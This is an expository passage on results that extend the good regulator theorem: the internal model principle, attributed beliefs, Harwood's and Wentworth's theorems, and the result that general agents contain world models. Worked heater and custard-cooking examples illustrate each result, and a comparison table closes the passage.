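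Sometimes the error doesn't indicate which correction to make. A room at 17°C needs more heat whatever made it cold, but in the example with four states of the pan, lumpy custard could mean that the cook should have taken action a in s1 or action b in s3. Besides a target of smooth custard and the ability to detect lumps, the cook needs to know the state of the pan or to try another action on the next pan.

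## Later theorems that require more inside the regulator

Conant and Ashby's theorem yields only a policy. Some later theorems show more about what the regulator must contain, usually because they assume more about what it can do. The heater with a gain of 99 leaves the room at 19.7°C on a cold day, and raising the gain narrows the gap to the target temperature without closing it. A heater that adds up its errors over time can close the gap completely. The *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham published in 1976, explains why. Roughly, a controller that cancels a disturbance exactly, and still does so after parts of the system change, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

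### An integrator against a constant disturbance

Suppose the heater reads the room temperature p once a minute and adds half the error to its present output o:

new o = o + 0.5(20 − p).

As before, p = o + d, where d is the temperature the room would have without heating. If d is −10°C and the heater starts from zero, the first error is 30 degrees and the output rises to 15. The room is then at 5°C, so the next error is 15 degrees and the output rises to 22.5. The error halves every minute, and the room approaches 20°C as the output approaches 30.

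Engineers call a component that adds up errors an *integrator*. Its output stops changing only when the error is zero, so the room can settle only at the target. If a fault halves the warmth from the heater, the output climbs to 60 and the room still settles at 20°C.

The copy inside this heater is easy to miss because the process it copies is so simple. A constant disturbance follows the rule "next d = d", and when the error is zero, the integrator follows the same rule, "next o = o". A zero error gives the heater no new information, but the cold is still there, so something in the heater must hold the output at 30 to keep opposing it.

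An integrator can fully cancel only constant disturbances. If the unheated temperature falls by one degree a minute, the output has to rise by one degree a minute, and this rule produces that rise only with a permanent error of two degrees. A second integrator, which stores the rate of change, can remove this error. To cancel a regular daily temperature swing exactly, the controller would need a part that oscillates with a period of 24 hours.

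The integrator is a poor world model. An output of 60 could mean that d is −10°C and the heater has lost half its effect, or that d is −40°C and the heater is fine, so we can't use the integrator to predict how warm the room would be at some other output. It stores a number that depends on the disturbance, but not a list of what to do in each circumstance.

### What the principle assumes

A heater with an outdoor thermometer can hit the target exactly without an integrator, but it misses as soon as part of it changes. The principle therefore has two versions, which Wonham (2018) states separately in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*. In the first, a controller that regulates perfectly using error feedback must have an internal model. In the second, regulation that stays perfect when the system's parameters change requires both error feedback and an internal model.

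Wonham proves the first version using only sets and functions. An outside process, such as the weather, runs by itself and drives the controller and the equipment it controls. The proof needs four conditions:

- Wherever the whole system starts, it settles into a pattern in which the state of the outside process determines everything else. Wonham compares the outside process to an orchestra and the rest to "an attentive but passive audience".
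- The error is zero once the system has settled.
- The controller responds to the outside only when there is an error. Otherwise its next state depends only on its present state.
- Any two states of the outside process eventually make a difference to the controller's state. Control theorists call this detectability.

While the error is zero, the controller therefore moves from one state to the next by its own rule. Each outside state corresponds to one controller state. We can let the outside process take a step and then look up the matching controller state, or look up the controller state first and then let the controller take a step. Both give the same result, so the controller copies the outside process step by step. The copy keeps different outside states distinct. If two of them corresponded to the same controller state, the controller would behave identically in both cases from then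 on, which detectability rules out.

For the second version, Wonham assumes that the parameters can vary enough to put everything outside the controller into any state. If regulation stays perfect throughout, the controller's next state can't depend on those outside states, which is the third condition again.

In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) object to two of these conditions. The third fails for many working controllers. A thermostat keeping a draughty room between 19 and 21°C must respond to draughts while the room is still within range, so it never runs on its own.

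They find the first condition, that the outside state determines everything else, "hard to motivate in practice". It can fail even when regulation is perfect. Suppose two heaters share a room and each adds a quarter of the error to its output. When d is −10°C, they both settle at 15 if they start from zero. If one starts at 10 and the other at zero, they settle at 20 and 10. The room is at 20°C in both cases, but the outside temperature doesn't determine the state of the controls.

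Without this condition, Baltieri and colleagues can still prove that the controller models the whole settled system, including itself. Their definition lets a model merge states as long as it preserves how one state leads to another, as the washing machine's display with two alternating lights does. A controller with only one state also counts as a model, as would a display with a single light that never went out, but they call such models trivial. They also note that a model in this sense is a map between two systems and belongs to an outside designer's description, unlike an internal model, which is a working part of the controller.

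### Beliefs attributed from outside

Virgo and colleagues, the same four researchers in a different order, do not rely on the principle's special conditions. They start from a good set G, the set of acceptable combinations of regulator state and environment state. G might concern the environment, such as a room's temperature, or the regulator itself, such as an animal's body temperature. An agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it.

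For each state x of the regulator, an observer can then collect the environment states that go with it in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

The observer treats ψ(x) as the regulator's belief about which state the environment might be in. The theorem is that these beliefs change sensibly. Suppose someone starts with the belief ψ(x), knows how the environment works, and sees the regulator's action and its next sensor reading. This person could rule out some environment states. The belief attributed to the regulator's next state includes every state that the person couldn't rule out. It may also include others, which Virgo and colleagues count as forgetting.

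The proof is short because the two conditions are the same fact in different notation. If x and y are together in R, so are their successors, which means the next y belongs to the next belief. Since R lies inside G, the regulator always "believes" that its goal is met.

For the heater with the integrator, let G contain every case in which the room is within one degree of 20°C. The errors keep halving, so a room in this range stays in it. When the output is 30, the observer attributes to the heater the belief that d is between −11 and −9°C. If the thermometer then reads 20.6°C, a person could work out that d is exactly −9.4°C. The heater lowers its output to 29.7, and the attributed belief becomes "between −10.7 and −8.7°C", which is consistent with the reading but much vaguer than the exact value.

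If we move the same heater to a house where it has half the effect, an output of 30 corresponds to a belief that d is between 4 and 6°C. The heater's state hasn't changed, so the belief can't be a property of the heater alone.

Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop regulates a door, in a sense, but it has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme, and the beliefs attributed to the detective should follow what the detective really knows. Unlike Conant and Ashby, Virgo and colleagues don't conclude that a designer must start by building a model. Their theorem covers deterministic systems and deals with what is possible rather than what is probable, and they say it isn't obvious how to extend it to systems with randomness.

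### Acting on partial information

In Conant and Ashby's 1970 proof, the regulator responds directly to the system's state S. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows the regulator to see only part of its environment, through an observation X that may leave S uncertain. It also allows the same action in the same state to lead to different outcomes.

Wentworth had already proved a similar result for regulators that maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcome. The simplest optimal regulators respond only to the *posterior*, the probability of each state given what the regulator has observed. Wentworth wasn't sure that this also held for regulators that minimise entropy. A regulator that maximises utility can choose its response to each observation separately, but with entropy the best response to one observation depends on the responses to the others.

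Harwood shows that it does hold. Suppose a regulator sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂ after the same observation. Its outcome distribution is then a mixture of the two it would get by always choosing r₁ or always choosing r₂ there. If those two distributions differ, the entropy of the mixture is higher than the average of their entropies, so at least one of the fixed choices gives lower entropy than the mixture.

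The cook who can't tell s2 from s3, for example, can't get the entropy of the outcome below 0.81 bits. If this cook takes a in s1 and b in s4, always taking a in the uncertain case reaches the minimum, though the custard is sometimes lumpy. Always taking b in that case also reaches it, though the custard is sometimes burnt. Tossing a coin between a and b in that case produces all three outcomes and an entropy of 1.06 bits.

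The same reasoning applies to two observations that lead to the same posterior. As far as the outcomes are concerned, a regulator that responds to them differently is choosing at random. This either raises the entropy or makes no difference, in which case it counts as unnecessary complexity. The action is therefore a function of the posterior.

Harwood calls this result behavioural rather than structural, since the regulator need not work out any probabilities. The policy improves on the one from 1970 by covering more realistic cases, but we know no more about what is inside the regulator.

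### A note for an order that hasn't arrived

Wentworth's replacement theorem, sometimes called the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, constrains what is inside the regulator because it assumes a delay between observing and acting. Suppose a cook examines the pan in the morning, leaves a note and goes home. In the evening an order arrives, and a second cook, who has the note but can't examine the pan, chooses what to do. In Wentworth's notation, X is the morning's observation, M is the note (or whatever else the regulator remembers), Y is the order and R is the action.

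If every customer wants smooth custard, the note needs only one bit, the letter a for s1 and s2 or b for s3 and s4. The letter is an instruction rather than a description of the pan. But some customers may order lumpy custard, and the table gives an action that works for each order.

| State of the pan | Smooth | Lumpy |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | a | b |
| s2 | a | c |
| s3 | b | a |
| s4 | b | c |

No two rows are the same, so the note has to distinguish all four states, which takes two bits.

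Wentworth's general result has four conditions:

- The regulator maximises expected utility.
- The first observation can influence the action only through M.
- M contains no more information than the best performance requires.
- For any two observations that lead to different posteriors, there is at least one possible task for which the best actions differ.

To simplify the proof, Wentworth also assumes there is only one best strategy. It follows that M is the same for two observations exactly when their posteriors are the same. If the posteriors are the same, every later task has the same best action, so a memory with no surplus information won't distinguish the two observations. If the posteriors differ, some task requires different actions, and the regulator can't choose them correctly unless M differs. Without the third condition, M must still distinguish observations with different posteriors,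 but it can also hold irrelevant details.

The fourth condition is demanding. Suppose one inspection leaves a 70% chance of s1 and a 30% chance of s2, while another leaves 60% and 40%. Since s1 is more likely in both cases, the best action is a for smooth custard and b for lumpy custard after either inspection, so the note doesn't have to distinguish them. But suppose a customer asks the cook to guess the state, and pays £1 for a correct guess of s1 or £2 for a correct guess of s2. After the first inspection, s1 is the better guess, worth 70p on average against 60p. After the second, s2 is better, worth 80p against 60p, so the note now has to include the odds. To force the note to record every possible posterior, the menu of tasks must contain a bet like this for every pair of posteriors.

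The delay and the variety of orders both matter. The cooks would not need a note if the second cook could examine the pan, and the note could contain just the decision if only one order were possible. Conant and Ashby's regulator responds to each state as it occurs and always faces the same outcome table, so neither condition arises in their theorem.

Of all these results, Wentworth's comes closest to requiring a stored specification. It assumes that the regulator has a memory and proves what information the memory must hold. That information could be stored as a description of the pan ("s3") or as a small recipe ("smooth: b, lumpy: a"). Both notes carry the same information, so either would satisfy the theorem.

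A reader of Wentworth's post raised the related objection that M alone doesn't contain the whole posterior. Different systems can lead to the same M, so one also needs to know how the regulator uses it. That seems right, and it applies equally to the note and the clerk's card.

The posterior is also about the state S, which need not include how the system works. If S includes the stove's strength, for example, the note must also record what the first cook learned about it, as long as it matters for some order. In the discussion of the post, Wentworth agreed that one could apply the argument to neural networks, whose weights store information from training for use on later inputs, but said that each case would need careful setup.

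### Predictions recovered from choices

An agent's choices at different odds can reveal the probabilities it acts on, as with the customer's £1 and £2. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind use this idea to recover a world model from an agent's behaviour. They challenge a view they trace to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it.

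Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Every state can be reached from every other, at least two actions are available, and the probability P of moving from state s to state s′ after action a never changes. The agent chooses its actions deterministically, based on a goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences, and its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's success probability must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

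From the policy of such an agent, one can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and 0.03 for goals of depth 501. Even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one (δ = 0.9), the error is at most 0.10 at depth 501. The bound is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, the error at depth 51 can be 0.02, which is twice P, so the agent may know very little about such events.

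Suppose milk catches 30% of the time when a cook turns the flame up high. We offer an excellent agent a choice of two goals. In ten trials, the milk must catch either at most r times or more than r times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. When r is 2, "at most" has a 38% chance of success, so the agent chooses "more than". When r is 3, "at most" has a 65% chance, so the agent switches. From the switch at 3, we can work out that the probability of the milk catching is between about 26% and 35%, and more trials would narrow the range. If the agent is good but not perfect, it may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact.

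The theorem has an exception for short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the size of an individual probability. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. A cook might prefer method a to method b because a produces smooth custard 90% of the time and b 80%, or because a produces it 2% of the time and b 1%. Conant and Ashby's regulator, which makes one choice with one immediate outcome, resembles these agents more than the general ones. Richens and colleagues don't accept the regulator's deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

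They also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from recordings of random behaviour, and those trained on longer recordings could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The estimated probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. This is encouraging for the method, although the environment was tiny.

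The result is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, because someone who has recovered the probabilities can predict the effects of actions under plans that the agent has never carried out. But Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, which the agent may not use for planning. In principle, a clerk could have a card that lists only the action to take for each goal and situation. The card would contain a world model in their sense, even though no probabilities are written on it.

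A card covering every goal would be absurdly large. Ten trials can come out in 1,024 ways, and any collection of these outcomes can be a goal, which makes about 10³⁰⁸ goals. Any real agent competent at all of them must have a more compact way to find its actions, and one obvious way is to calculate them from probabilities. However, the proof needs only n of the goals to estimate a probability, and a card for those would be short.

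They also write that a general agent must have *learned* its world model. But their proof starts from a finished policy, as Conant and Ashby's does, so it applies equally to an agent whose designer supplied everything.

The recovered model can also leave out causes. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, which shows that agents that cope with changes to the environment itself need a causal model. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can achieve its goals without knowing which affects the other, but it may need to know this once somebody interferes with one of them.

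*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the main restrictions by letting the agent act at random and see only part of its environment. For random agents in a fully visible environment, the estimate is less exact. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the guaranteed error rises from 0.07 to 0.12.

A random agent must also have a δ below one half, because an agent could toss a coin between "at most r" and "more than r" and pursue whichever goal comes up. It would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing about P. Cifuentes concludes that an agent above that level of competence can't use randomness to avoid learning about its environment.

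Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals that the agent has to be good at. The agent only needs to handle choices between two sequences of steps, and the error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

### The results compared

The table sets these results beside the 1970 theorem. "Posterior" again means the probabilities of the system's states given what the regulator has observed.

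| Result | Main assumptions | What must exist | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby's theorem | sees the state, achieves minimum entropy, has no unnecessary randomness | a function from states to actions | policy |
| Harwood's generalisation | as above, but may see only part of the state and face random outcomes | a function from posteriors to actions | policy |
| Internal model principle | corrects errors exactly, runs on its own at zero error, settles into a pattern fixed by the outside process | a running copy of the process behind the disturbance | built-in model of the disturbance only |
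| Attributed beliefs | stays within a good set | a consistent way to interpret its states as beliefs | model in the observer's description, possibly trivial |
| Wentworth's replacement theorem | acts optimally, after a delay, on a limited memory and for varied tasks | a memory equivalent to the posterior | stored record, either of the state or of what to do |
| World-model theorem | does nearly as well as possible at many goals with several steps | a policy from which one can calculate the environment's probabilities | world model, in no particular format |
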